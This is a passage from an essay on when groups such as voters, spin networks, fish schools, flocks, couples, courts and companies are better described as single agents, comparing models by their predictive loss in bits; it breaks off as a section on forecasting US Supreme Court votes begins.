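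But a loaded three-sided die would do just as well as the single player. It also needs one number, the frequency of the good arm, and it has no goals. Distinguishing the two would require changing something, for example telling every voter that the good outcome has moved to the second arm. A single player with the same α and the new information would then choose the second arm, as the group presumably would, but the die would have to be loaded again.

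A model of the voters may predict better than a single-player model when voters' preferences can differ. Suppose voters who want the usual outcome always choose the good arm, and the rest choose either of the other two at random. In a group of four, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four want the other outcome, in which case the group never picks the good arm. The single player is assumed to prefer the usual outcome, so its best fit is an α of 0, which means choosing at random, and encoding 100 of the group's choices takes 158 bits. A model of the voters needs 100 bits, plus a few to specify what each voter wants. Letting the single player's preference vary would fix this case, but it would not help with a group that chooses the good arm half the time because its members are evenly split between the two outcomes.

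In that group, the single-agent model is as accurate as a model of the voters as long as nobody interferes. But the group would pick the good arm every time if someone switched off the 50 of its 100 voters who want the other outcome. In a group of 100 identical voters who each pick the good arm half the time, switching off 50 would change nothing. The two groups make statistically identical choices beforehand, so the fitted α is the same for both, and only someone who has looked at the votes can predict which group will change.

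### Spins that infer together

A spin is a unit that is either up (+1) or down (−1), and physicists use networks of spins to model magnets. In *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022) designed each spin in such a network as an active inference agent and derived the whole network's behavior without any fitting.

Each spin assumes that its neighbours' states are noisy signs of one hidden state, which is also either up or down. It works out the probability that the hidden state is up, then sets itself to up with that probability. If $D$ is the number of neighbours that are up minus the number that are down, the probability is

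$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(\zeta + \gamma D)}}$$

Here γ is the reliability assigned to a spin's neighbours, and ζ is the spin's initial bias towards up. With γ at 0.5 and no initial bias, a spin with three neighbours up and one down points up with probability 0.88.

If the spins update one at a time, the network spends more time in some arrangements than in others. The long-run probability of an arrangement is proportional to $e^{-E}$, where

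$$E = -\gamma \sum_{\text{pairs}} \sigma_i \sigma_j - \zeta \sum_i \sigma_i$$

Each σ is the state of one spin, and the first sum runs over connected pairs. Arrangements where neighbours agree have a low $E$, so they are common. For two connected spins with γ at 0.5 and no leaning, the formula gives a 73% chance that they agree.

If certain spins are held fixed to represent data, the remaining spins visit each of their possible arrangements with a frequency proportional to its probability given the data. A Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, makes inferences in the same way. So a network in which each spin makes a small inference about its neighbours also makes one large inference as a single system. Heins and colleagues show that this holds even if each pair of spins has its own γ.

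The match is exact, as it is for the bees in a large swarm, but Heins and colleagues call it "very fragile". They find that some changes to the parts destroy it, and two spins are enough to show how.

If the two spins update at the same moment, each responding to the other's previous state, and nothing else changes, they agree only half the time, because two spins that disagree tend to swap states and go on disagreeing. A group description that still gives a 73% probability of agreement has an average log loss of 1.17 bits for each well-separated observation of whether they agree, which is worse than the 1 bit for a coin flip. Heins and colleagues derived the formula for spins that all update together. So a group-level description still exists, but choosing the right one requires knowing whether the spins update together or in turn.

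We can also give two spins different values of γ, the reliability each assigns to the other. Suppose that A responds to B as before, with γ at 0.5, while B ignores A and turns up or down with equal probability whenever it updates. If we pick one spin at random to update at each step, the two agree about 62% of the time. A group description with a single, weaker connection between them, γ at about 0.235, reproduces that figure. It also predicts that holding either spin up will make the other turn up 62% of the time. But A turns up 73% of the time when we hold B up, and B turns up half the time when we hold A up. A Boltzmann machine receives its data by having some of its spins held fixed, so this group description fails when the network is used for inference.

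The equivalence also depends on each spin's model of its neighbours. If that model treated each neighbour as reflecting a separate hidden state instead of a shared one, the spin's response might no longer depend on a simple sum over its neighbours. Heins and colleagues leave open whether the whole network would then still do anything recognisable as inference.

They call the network a passive agent, not an active inference agent, because it infers but only samples from a belief and does not choose actions to pursue a goal. They note that this conflicts with the claim in some of the literature that such systems are agents "all the way down".

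They fitted nothing to data, so they had no competing model to score. Where their conditions hold, the two descriptions give the same long-run probabilities by construction, and neither is shorter, since the group's formula uses the same γ and ζ as the individual spins. A fair comparison would run the network with spins taking turns, with spins updating together and with one-sided connections, hold some spins fixed in each case, and total each description's prediction loss in bits. Each of these changes alters one rule in the spin model but requires a new formula for the group, if one exists.

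### A fish school with one belief

In October 2026, Conor Heins, who had also worked on the voter and spin studies, published a study of a simulated fish school. The simulation builds on earlier research on golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water but cannot individually tell which way the water gets darker. Each simulated fish swims more slowly where it is darker, stays near its neighbours and lines up with them. The school still follows a moving dark patch. Fish on its dark side slow down, which changes their positions relative to the rest, and the school turns as the fish keep close and line up.

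Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, gives the school one belief about the direction in which the water darkens and how steeply. The belief comes from differences in speed between fish. If one of two fish is slower, the water is probably darker on its side, but the pair gives no information about the gradient at right angles to the line between them. A third fish off that line provides this information. The model divides the school into four overlapping circular windows, estimates the gradient in each and combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. It then predicts the school's heading from its previous course and its belief about where the dark water lies.

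Heins simulated schools of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 fish, running each size 64 times with different random seeds. At 64 fish, the cosine between the direction of the school's belief and the true gradient at the school's centre averaged 0.97, which corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. At 256 fish, it averaged 0.54, or about 57 degrees. A school that large covers water that darkens in different directions in different places, so a single belief fits it less well, even where the estimates in the separate windows remain good.

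The model's belief was also overconfident in larger schools. Heins divided the squared error of each window's estimate by the variance the model assigned to it. The average should be 1, but with 16 runs per size it was above 1 in schools of 32 or more and reached 2.98 at 128. If the errors spread equally in all directions, a variance three times too small adds about 1.3 bits to the log loss of each estimate. The whole school's belief was even more overconfident. In a separate check on schools of 64, its 95% region contained the true gradient only 47% of the time. One cause is that the windows overlap, so the model counts some fish twice, but assigning each fish to a single window raised the figure only to 53%.

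To check that the speeds carried the information, Heins shuffled them among nearby fish before estimating the gradient. In schools of 64, the cosine fell from 0.97 to about 0.01. This shows that an observer can estimate the gradient from the fish's speeds and positions, but not that anything in the school holds the estimate, because the shuffling changed only the inputs to the calculation, not the fish's movements. Heins accepts that a direct test would have to find a physical quantity in the school that changes over time as the belief should.

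The evidence that the school acts on its belief is the agreement between its predicted heading and its next movement. Heins measured this agreement against a baseline of headings shuffled among different moments. It averaged about 0.59 and declined with school size.

Heins also tried to explain why larger schools find darker water. The measure of success, the darkness of the fish's surroundings divided by that of an unrelated simulated field, rose with group size. For each size, Heins averaged how closely the predicted headings pointed along the true gradient, then fitted a straight line to predict success from these averages. The line accounted for about 90% of the variation in success (R² ≈ 0.90).

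The R² of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks. Heins fitted the line on half of the runs and calculated R² on the other half, but also used that other half to choose among 20 candidate models, with R² making up 30% of the selection score. The 0.90 therefore does not come from held-out data. Heins acknowledges this and calls for new simulations with every parameter fixed beforehand. The line also relates averages for only seven group sizes. Success rose by about 0.085 each time the school doubled in size, so a line fitted to the number of doublings, without using belief, might have done nearly as well.

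### What a fair contest for the school would need

The shuffled headings are a weak baseline because they contain no information about the moment being predicted, including the direction in which the school was already moving. The heading model has access to that direction, and a school that was swimming north a moment ago will often still be swimming north. A better first baseline is persistence alone, which is the same model with the belief removed. Without its score, we can't tell how much of the 0.59 comes from the belief.

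The second rival should model the individual fish. The simulator itself would be unbeatable over one step, because it adds only about 0.3 degrees of random error to each fish's heading, but copying its code would prove little. A fairer component model would assume that fish are attracted to their neighbours and align with them by unknown amounts, and estimate those amounts from the training runs. It could also treat each fish as an agent with an expectation about its distance from others, as in the earlier model by Heins, Millidge and colleagues.

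All the candidates should give a probability to each possible direction of the school's next movement, on simulations not used to build them, so that their log losses are comparable. Scoring predictions 20 steps ahead as well as one would also be useful, because small errors about individual fish build up when a model runs forward, and the single belief might predict about as well over the longer period.

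Unlike with a honeybee swarm, treating the school as one agent doesn't save much measurement. The school's belief is calculated from the position and speed of the fish in its windows, which covered 55 fish on average in the schools of 64. A fish-by-fish model also takes little computation, since even the largest school has only about 33,000 pairs of fish. Any advantage of the one-agent model would therefore have to be in accuracy or the number of parameters.

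Heins already simulated an intervention for which the two descriptions would make different predictions. In some runs, the fish still slowed down in the dark but no longer attracted or aligned with one another. An observer could still infer the gradient from their speeds, at least while some of them are close together. The heading model, with its parameters unchanged, would therefore still predict that the school turns towards the dark. A model of the fish would predict no such turn, because nothing would make a fish change course when another slows down. Heins measured how dark the fish's surroundings were in these runs and found that success rose less with group size. Comparing the predicted headings with the actual ones in the same runs would show whether the belief guides the school or merely describes its speeds.

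Adding a rule that the school acts on its belief only when its members respond to one another would fix the prediction. But the rule would have to refer to the members, like the rule for an inheritance in the betting market.

### Information that no single bird has

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, asked whether a flock contains information that its members lack. They offer a different kind of evidence for a group agent, because they did not fit a model to the group's behaviour or score any predictions.

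Their 100 simulated birds sit on a grid, and each is an active inference agent that infers its heading from its neighbours'. Early in the run, a predator appears at a random place for one step. Another appears 30 steps later, when a large flock has formed. Birds that sense a predator turn in random directions, and their alarm spreads to neighbours.

The researchers then measured "synergy", the information about the predator's location that two birds give together but neither gives alone. For example, someone who sees only one of two tossed coins learns nothing about whether they landed the same way up, but someone who sees both knows. Averaged over 1,000 simulations and all 4,950 pairs of birds, synergy about the second predator rose above the level the researchers found when they shuffled its location at random. For the first predator, it did so only among birds that were close together.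 The information from single birds was indistinguishable from zero for both predators.

Maisto and colleagues call this a form of implicit collective knowledge. That label needs caution, because the two coins carry a full bit of synergy and nobody would call them an agent. Knowledge also usually affects what its owner does, and synergy alone doesn't show that the flock uses the information. The researchers do report that the large flock responded faster to the predator, but the response was that its birds stopped flying in the same direction. The faster response may simply reflect that an aligned flock has more alignment to lose. The birds were still lining up when the first predator appeared, and a few random turns would hardly have shown when they already pointed in many directions.

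Shuffling the predator's location, like shuffling the fish's headings, rules out chance. It cannot show that describing the flock is better than describing its birds, because all the synergy in the simulation arose from birds following their own rules and responding to their neighbours, and a model of those birds would reproduce it. To justify describing the flock as one agent, someone would have to write down what it believes and wants, use that to predict something, such as how the birds regroup after an attack, and show that the prediction is better or shorter than one made from the birds.

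## Households modelled as one consumer

Economists have tested, mostly on couples, whether a group acts as one agent. They check whether one person with fixed tastes could have made a couple's purchases, and then whether two people who bargain could have. Nobody knows the rules by which a couple decides, so the bargaining description leaves most of those rules unspecified.

### One set of tastes or two

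In standard demand theory, a person has a utility function over baskets of goods and buys the basket with the highest utility that she can afford. The unitary model applies this to a whole household, with one utility function and one budget. Its defenders can argue that the partners agree or that one of them decides for both. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, pointed out that demand theory is about individuals, although economists usually applied it to households with many members.

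Pierre-André Chiappori had proposed an alternative in 1988, the collective model, in which each partner has a utility function. It doesn't say how the partners settle their differences, only that the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other affordable choice would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. In the usual version, the couple acts as if it maximised

$$u_A + \mu\, u_B$$

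where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the partners' utilities and $\mu$ is B's bargaining weight. The weight can change with prices, with the partners' incomes, or with anything else that strengthens one of them.

If $\mu$ never changes, the sum is a fixed utility function, and the couple buys what a single consumer with that function would buy. The test can therefore detect only changes in the bargain, and a couple that disagrees about every purchase but always settles on the same terms would pass as one agent.

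### What a price change reveals

Suppose the price of good $j$ rises. The household's purchases of good $i$ may change because $j$ is now relatively dearer, and also because the household has become poorer. The second effect disappears if someone gives the household just enough money to afford its old basket. The corrected response is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\partial q_i}{\partial p_j} + q_j \frac{\partial q_i}{\partial m}$$

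where $q_i$ is the quantity of good $i$, $p_j$ is the price of good $j$ and $m$ is total spending. The table of these responses for all pairs of goods is the Slutsky matrix. For a consumer with one utility function it must be symmetric, so $s_{ij} = s_{ji}$.

In an invented example, Anna and Ben spend $100 a week on coffee, tea and food, each of which costs $1 a unit. Each controls half the money. Anna spends half of hers on coffee, Ben spends half of his on tea, and the rest goes on food, so they buy 25 units of coffee, 25 of tea and 50 of food. If the price of tea rises by 10% and someone gives them $2.50 to make up for it, Anna has $51.25 and buys 25.625 units of coffee, 0.625 more than before. If the price of coffee rises instead, tea purchases also increase by 0.625, so the couple behaves like one consumer.

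Now suppose that when the price of tea rises, Ben persuades Anna that he should have 51% of the money. Her coffee purchases then rise by only 0.11 units. If a rise in the price of coffee doesn't change the split, it still raises tea purchases by 0.625 units, so the matrix is no longer symmetric.

An efficient couple can break symmetry only in a particular way. Browning and Chiappori showed that its Slutsky matrix is a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank one:

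$$S = \Sigma + u v^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $u_i$ is the change in purchases of good $i$ when the bargaining weight rises, and $v_j$ is the change in the weight when the price of good $j$ rises and the household is compensated. "Rank one" means that each entry of the second matrix is a product $u_i v_j$. In the example, the household buys half a unit less coffee and half a unit more tea for each dollar that moves from Anna to Ben, whichever price change caused the move.

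The number of goods determines how much each model rules out. With two goods, symmetry holds automatically, as Gunsilius and Sithole (2025) note in *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry*. A compensated household can only trade one good for the other at the going prices, so the two responses have to match. With three goods, symmetry imposes one equality, but a shift in bargaining could explain any failure of it. The rank-one condition requires the matrix of mismatches, $S - S^{\mathsf T}$, to have rank at most two, which is always true with four goods or fewer because the household spends its whole budget. With five goods, the one-consumer model has to satisfy six equalities and the efficient-couple model only one.

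### Canadian couples and Canadian singles

Browning and Chiappori tested both models on a series of Canadian household budget surveys that sampled different households each time. They used a demand system, a set of formulas for the share of spending that goes to each good. In a standard version, the share $w_i$ is

$$w_i = a_i + \sum_j \gamma_{ij} \ln p_j + \beta_i \ln (m/P)$$

where $P$ is an index of all prices. Symmetry then requires that $\gamma_{ij} = \gamma_{ji}$ for every pair of goods.

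Their data rejected the one-consumer model for couples but not for people living alone, and did not reject the collective model for couples. The people living alone serve as a control, because the one-consumer model should have been rejected for them too if the survey were unreliable or if people in general did not behave as the theory predicts.

A weakness of this method is that it relies on a formula. Gunsilius and Sithole warn that such tests cannot distinguish a real violation of symmetry from a badly chosen formula. For example, a formula might suit single people but fit couples poorly. Dropping the formula is difficult because households differ in their tastes. Gunsilius and Sithole cite a 2025 proof by Kono that the Slutsky matrix averaged over households can't be used to determine whether symmetry holds. They show that the whole distribution of purchases gives more information than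 the average. Their test looks at how purchases of one good are distributed among households that buy the same amount of another, and how this distribution changes with prices and income. Symmetry restricts these changes if tastes are independent of prices and income after accounting for observed differences.

The control has also come under question. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tested whether single and partnered people have the same range of tastes. Nobody sees what each partner would buy alone, so he checked whether a couple's joint purchases would still be an efficient bargain if the man had a given single man's tastes and the woman had a given single woman's. He then tested whether the purchases in a survey could all come from a mixture of groups, each made up of a couple, a single man and a single woman whose tastes match in this way. He rejected this in Dutch, Russian and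 Spanish data.

People may change what they want when they live together, or those who form couples may differ from those who don't. In either case, part of Browning and Chiappori's comparison remains valid, because symmetry must hold for any individual with stable tastes. But the results for single people would no longer show that the demand formula is adequate for people in couples.

### Paying the mother instead of the father

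Because the one-consumer model gives a household a single utility function and a single budget, it also implies income pooling, meaning that spending depends only on total income and not on who brings it in. Simply comparing couples in which the wife earns more with couples in which she earns less is a poor test of income pooling, because differences between people may affect both their earnings and their tastes.

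In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) studied a British policy change in the late 1970s that transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. If couples pooled their income, the transfer should not have changed what families bought. But they found strong evidence in the British Family Expenditure Survey that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing when the policy changed.

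This is close to an intervention test, since the policy changed one part of the household's circumstances and left most of the rest alone. But it happened only once, and to all families with children. Other changes in Britain at the time, such as in fashion or women's employment, could have moved clothing purchases in the same direction. A later analysis of household-level data makes this less likely, because it found similar shifts over a wide range of goods among families with children and none among married couples without children, whom the reform didn't affect.

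The collective model allows the shift to go either way. It predicts the direction only if we also assume that the person who receives the money gains bargaining power. The one-consumer model made the riskier prediction, which was wrong.

A couple can also pass the income pooling test without making any joint decisions. Suppose both partners pay towards the heating, each deciding alone how much, and £10 a week of his income becomes hers. If she then pays £10 more and he pays £10 less, the heating and everything else stay the same. Economists who worked through this case concluded that benefits aimed at one partner may sometimes have no effect on what the household buys.

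Most pooling tests use clothing because surveys usually record other purchases for the household as a whole. Beznoska (2023), in *Testing the Income Pooling Hypothesis and its Link to the Taxation*, a study of German couples, acknowledges that clothing and footwear are a small share of consumption and only a proxy for what each person consumes. Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994), in *Income and Outcomes*, assumed that couples are efficient, which let them use ordinary spending data to estimate how incomes affect who gets what. They found that in Canadian couples without children, spending on each partner depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages. A one-consumer model can't represent this result because it has no variable for what each partner gets.

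### Purchases that contradict each other

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, looked for sets of purchases that no consumer with stable tastes could have made. They used no demand formula and did not assume that households have similar tastes.

For example, suppose that wine costs $2 and chocolate $1, and a couple buys four units of wine and two of chocolate for $10. It could have bought two of wine and four of chocolate for $8, so it must prefer the first basket. The next year the prices are swapped, and the couple buys two of wine and four of chocolate, again for $10, when the first basket would have cost $8. Now it seems to prefer the second. One person with stable tastes would not do this, but a couple might if the partner who prefers wine decided in the first year and the other decided in the second.

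The economists applied this test to eight rounds of a Russian survey that followed the same households from 1994 to 2003. They kept 108 people living alone and 148 couples living with no one else, all of them employed, and used data on their purchases of 21 kinds of goods, from bread to rent. None of the people living alone contradicted themselves, but 31 of the couples (21%) did. If every household had been equally likely to fail the test, the chance that all 31 failures would be couples would be less than one in ten million.

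The economists then tested whether each couple's purchases could have come from an efficient bargain between two people with stable tastes, allowing any division of money in each year. All 148 couples passed.

### Charging for freedom

The collective model looks clearly better on these results, but a model that allows almost any purchases will seldom fail. Cherchye and colleagues therefore also calculated how often each model would reject random purchases. For each couple, they simulated 1,000 purchase histories in which the couple spent its actual budget on random baskets and left out goods about as often as it really did.

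They also tested a family of models between the two extremes. Each year one partner gets a share α of the spending and the other gets the rest, and the partners can swap shares from year to year. With α at 50%, this is the same as the one-consumer model. With α at 0%, one partner decides everything in any given year.

We can use their figures to calculate what economists call predictive success, which is the percentage of real couples that pass minus the percentage of random shoppers that pass. The score is 100 for a model that rules out nearly everything except what couples really do, and zero for a model that allows everything.

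| Smaller partner's share | Couples that pass (%) | Random shoppers that pass (%) | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (one consumer) | 79.05 | 87.37 | −8.32 |
| 49% | 89.19 | 89.83 | −0.64 |
| 45% | 99.32 | 95.95 | +3.37 |
| 40% | 100.00 | 97.85 | +2.15 |
| 0% | 100.00 | 99.95 | +0.05 |

The one-consumer model scores below zero because 31 of the 148 couples made choices inconsistent with a single set of tastes, while about 19 would have done so if they had all bought random baskets. The score counts only these contradictions and ignores how well a model predicts the amount of bread or rent, so it doesn't show that couples shop at random.

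The general collective model does hardly any better. Any couple that passes the test in the bottom row also passes the general one. If all 148 couples had bought random baskets, the chance that every couple passed would have been at least 92.5%, so the fact that none failed is almost no evidence for the model.

The models in the middle rows make more specific predictions. With α at 40%, the chance that 148 random shoppers would all pass is 3.7%, so the fact that every household passed is worth 4.8 bits of evidence over random choice. Five bee swarms on Appledore Island gave about the same amount of evidence for the best-box model. The economists tried ten values of α, so specifying this one uses up 3.3 of the 4.8 bits.

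The middle rows also show that most of the couples' contradictions were small. If we let the split vary between 49.5% and 50.5%, 12 of the 31 failing couples pass, while failures among random shoppers fall by only 7%. If we let it vary between 45% and 55%, all but one of the 31 pass, and random failures fall by about two-thirds. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment by Bruyneel and Cherchye, the collective model that did best on fit and power let bargaining weights vary only a little.

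I think a changing bargain is a likelier explanation for the small contradictions than errors in the data. Each round of the survey covered only one week's purchases, and the prices were regional averages, but this was equally true for people living alone, none of whom failed. However, two people's shopping may vary more from week to week than one person's.

Cherchye and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which a couple's split can change only in years when its purchases would otherwise contradict each other. Predictive success then rises to about 10 for low values of α, well above anything in the table. I don't trust this figure much, because the researchers used the couples' own purchases to choose the years of change. For the 117 couples with no contradictions, the stricter test is just the one-consumer test they had already passed. The random shoppers apparently had to change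 their split in the same years as the real couple, since about 10% of them failed even with α at 0%. A fair comparison would let each random shopper choose its own years, or fix the years for everyone in advance, for example to those when a partner's wage changed.

### A rejected model can forecast better

None of these tests scores forecasts on held-out data. Symmetry tests check whether a restriction holds exactly, while a forecaster only needs to know whether imposing it improves predictions. Imposing a false restriction adds error, but it also reduces noise because there are fewer numbers to estimate.

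With 21 goods, as in the Russian survey, an unrestricted demand system has 400 free price responses. Symmetry imposes 190 equalities, which leaves 210. The model of an efficient couple has 37 more, for a total of 247.

Suppose that all 190 equalities are false, and that each mismatch is 0.7 times the standard error of its estimate. A conventional test that combines all 190 would reject symmetry more than 98% of the time. If estimating one number adds one unit of forecast error, imposing symmetry removes 190 units of noise and adds 190 × 0.7², or about 93 units, because the restriction is false.

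| Model | Error from estimating | Error from false restrictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions on price responses | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Efficient couple | 247 | 0 | 247 |
| One consumer | 210 | 93 | 303 |

The one-consumer model, although rejected, would forecast better than a model without restrictions. The collective model, which treats the household as an efficient couple, would do better than both if the mismatches had the rank-one form. It would lose part of its advantage if the couple weren't efficient and the mismatches didn't have that form.

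The ranking also depends on the amount of data. With four times as many observations, the mismatches would be 1.4 standard errors each, and the one-consumer model's error from false restrictions would rise to about 372 units, putting it behind both rivals. With a quarter as many, this error would fall to 23 units, and the model would be the best of the three. These figures are only arithmetic and assume independent estimates, but they show why rejecting a model in a large survey is weak evidence about which model to use for a small one.

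A direct test would fit each model to the first six rounds of a panel that follows the same households, then compare the log losses of the models' forecasts for the last two. It should include a simple baseline that predicts each household will spend the same share on each good as before. The Russian survey has only eight rounds per household, too few to estimate 210 price responses for one couple, so the models would have to assume that similar couples respond alike. Hubner's result suggests that researchers should not use data on people living alone to fill in the couples' missing data.

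### When one consumer is good enough

Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, note that general principles may favour one framework over another, since the unitary (one-consumer) model arguably conflicts with the idea that individuals, not groups, have preferences. That argument doesn't depend on how well the model predicts. The model predicts well as long as the bargain between household members doesn't change. Over eight rounds, the purchases of 117 of the 148 Russian couples were consistent with those of one consumer with stable tastes, but the test was too weak for this to be strong evidence for the model.

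The unitary model is probably adequate for forecasting how much fuel households will buy after a small tax rise. The tax hardly changes either partner's position, and small shifts within couples matter little for the total. Much research on saving and work over a lifetime still uses this model, partly because early collective models were static and could not handle decisions that span many years.

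The model predicts poorly when a policy or event changes which partner has the money, as the British reform did. It could also predict poorly after a job loss or a law that changes what each partner would get in a divorce. Predicting the effect of such changes requires some description of the two partners, even a crude one.

A one-consumer model also can't identify who in the household is poor. In the Philippines, inequality within households accounts for an estimated 30 to 40% of the inequality between individuals, based on body measurements. The model leaves out that part even if it forecasts the household's total spending well.

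Describing a household as an efficient couple sometimes fails too. Farming households in rural Burkina Faso used inputs less intensively on women's plots than on comparable men's plots. Moving some inputs to the women's plots would probably have produced a bigger harvest for the household to divide, so the allocation was not efficient. A better model of these households would have two people with separate plots who don't fully cooperate.

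## Courts and companies

Economists have to guess how couples settle disagreements, but courts and company boards write down their procedures. Their members vote, and a rule turns the votes into one judgment. Anyone who knows the votes and the rule can work out the result, which seems to favor a component-level description. But Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that some of these groups are agents in their own right, because a group can't always be consistent and also agree with most of its members.

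### Three judges and a builder

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes his client damages. He does if the two had a valid contract ($p$) and he failed to do what it required ($q$). Otherwise he owes nothing.

| | Valid contract? ($p$) | Not carried out? ($q$) | Damages? ($p$ and $q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
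| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. With the same opinions among its judges, a court will award damages if it votes on the two questions and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes only on damages. If every judge answered each question by flipping a coin, the paradox would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or 9%. With nine judges, it would arise about 20% of the time.

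List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved in 2002 that replacing majority voting with some other simple rule doesn't help. They considered rules that take in every member's judgments on connected propositions and return a judgment for the group on each. They asked for four things:

- the rule works whatever consistent judgments the members hold
- it gives every member the same influence
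- it treats every proposition alike, so the same pattern of support always has the same effect
- the group ends up accepting either each proposition or its negation, without contradicting itself

No rule does all four. For three judges the proof is short. If members and propositions all count alike, the group's decision on a proposition can depend only on how many members support it. Whenever two judges support a proposition, one supports its negation, and the group must accept exactly one of the two. So either two supporters are always enough and one never is, or one is always enough and two never are. With the votes in the table, a court using the first rule accepts $p$ and $q$ but refuses damages, and a court using the second rejects both $p$ and $q$ but awards damages. With an even number of members, a tie gives a proposition and its negation the same support, so the group would have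 to accept both or neither.

Mongin (2018) reports in *Judgment Aggregation* that other theorems soon superseded this one. A group can still be consistent if it gives up one of the four requirements, for example by letting one judge decide everything, or by treating some propositions as premises and deriving the rest from them.

A group may also avoid the paradox because of who its members happen to be. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that the paradox disappears if the members' views line up, meaning that we can place the judges in a row so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle, whose views are consistent. Our three judges can't be lined up. The votes on $p$ put judge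 3 at one end and the votes on $q$ put judge 2 at the other, so judge 1, the only one in favour of damages, would have to stand between two judges who oppose damages.

If a court does line up this way, describing it as one agent comes to the same thing as describing its middle judge.

### A company that does what every member opposes

Pettit's example is a company owned by its workers, who have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against a danger at work. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

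| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the workers vote on the three questions and act on the answers, the company will give up the pay rise even though every worker thinks it shouldn't. Someone who had polled the workers about the rise itself would have predicted the opposite.

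List and Pettit also describe a less rigid procedure. Members vote on connected questions one at a time and compare each new majority with the earlier ones. When they find a contradiction, they change one of their answers. The court in our example could award damages after all, decide that the contract was invalid, or decide that the builder carried it out. If we know only that the court will make itself consistent with a single change, these three possibilities remain, and it takes another 1.6 bits to state which one the judges choose. To predict their choice better, we would need to know something about the judges or the court's earlier rulings.

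Pettit uses such cases to argue that group agents are not "theoretical fictions", by which he means things a theory of society could drop without loss. He gives roughly three reasons.

A group's attitudes can stay the same while its members' views vary. Three judges can have 64 combinations of opinions about $p$ and $q$, and a court that votes on the premises awards damages in 16 of them. Companies also keep policies for years while staff come and go. On Pettit's view, someone who knows the policy knows something they couldn't learn from a list of the members' opinions at any one moment. Dennett makes a similar point about the stockbroker, whose order is the same whichever finger movements he makes to place it.

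Pettit also thinks that members are under pressure to keep the group's attitudes consistent, as well as their own. A company that tells its bank it will expand and its suppliers that it will close will soon lose both. Members therefore vote for things they would reject if they were deciding alone, and we can explain their votes only by mentioning the group's earlier commitments.

His remaining reason concerns outsiders. Suppose a supplier has a ten-year contract with a company, and everyone who negotiated it for the company has since left. The supplier can't expect people who no longer work there to honor it, and the new managers never promised him anything. He has to hold the company itself to the contract, which means treating it as something that can make and break promises.

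### Figures of speech and tactical votes

The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought that lawyers treat a body of people as a single subject only as a fiction, to keep their sentences short. Anthony Quinton held in 1975 that attributing a belief to a group is a metaphorical, indirect way of attributing it to its members. For example, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are.

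Pettit's company is a counterexample to that translation, since it decides to give up the pay rise although none of its members thinks it should. Quinton's defenders need a longer translation, such as "the workers agreed to abide by their votes on three questions, and those votes came out in favour". This still mentions only workers, and it is close to what Rupert and Ludwig would say. Rupert claims that every group-mind explanation has a rival in terms of individuals. That claim can hold even when a group's decision differs from its majority's view, because the rival explanation can include the voting rule. On Ludwig's view, a company signs a contract when someone its members have given that job signs it, and no additional agent is involved.

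Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, challenges the argument by asking what members do when they can predict how a vote will go. Worker A believes the danger is serious but doesn't want to lose her pay rise, so she can vote that it isn't. Only worker C then votes that the danger is serious, so the company rejects that premise and A gets her rise. B and C can do the same with other premises. The group's judgments then depend on what the members want and what they expect from each other. Moen concludes that group agency can be a useful fiction but that the real agents are the individuals. In another paper, Moen challenges the view that ascribing agency to groups helps us predict and explain what they do, but allows that we may be right to hold some groups responsible.

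Data could settle part of this dispute. Suppose the workers' company faces ten decisions in which the premises point one way and its members' wishes the other, and it follows the premises in eight. If the company is described as an agent that acts on its stated premises, with a 10% error rate, encoding the ten decisions takes 7.9 bits. If it is described as workers who vote tactically until they get what they want, with the same error rate, encoding them takes 26.9 bits, so the first description predicts better. If the company had followed its members' wishes in eight of the decisions, the scores would be reversed and Moen would be right about this company.

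But an individualist who lost that contest could switch to a third description, in which each worker votes honestly on the premises and then carries out the result. It gives the same probabilities as the description of the company, so no record of decisions could distinguish them, just as free moves couldn't distinguish the pair of robots from one robot avoiding the other. Pettit wouldn't be surprised, since he thinks the group's judgments depend on what its members do. People can still dispute whether the third description leaves anything out, but scores in bits can't settle that, or what Quinton's sentence about the working class means, or whom the supplier should sue.

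Testing whether groups follow their premises requires a record of members' opinions, which few companies keep. A court that publishes every judge's vote comes much closer to having one.

### Forecasting nine justices

The US Supreme Court has nine justices, who mostly review the decisions of lower courts and either affirm or reverse them. The Court publishes how each justice voted, so researchers can predict the nine votes, add them up to predict the Court's decision, and check both the votes and the decision against the record.

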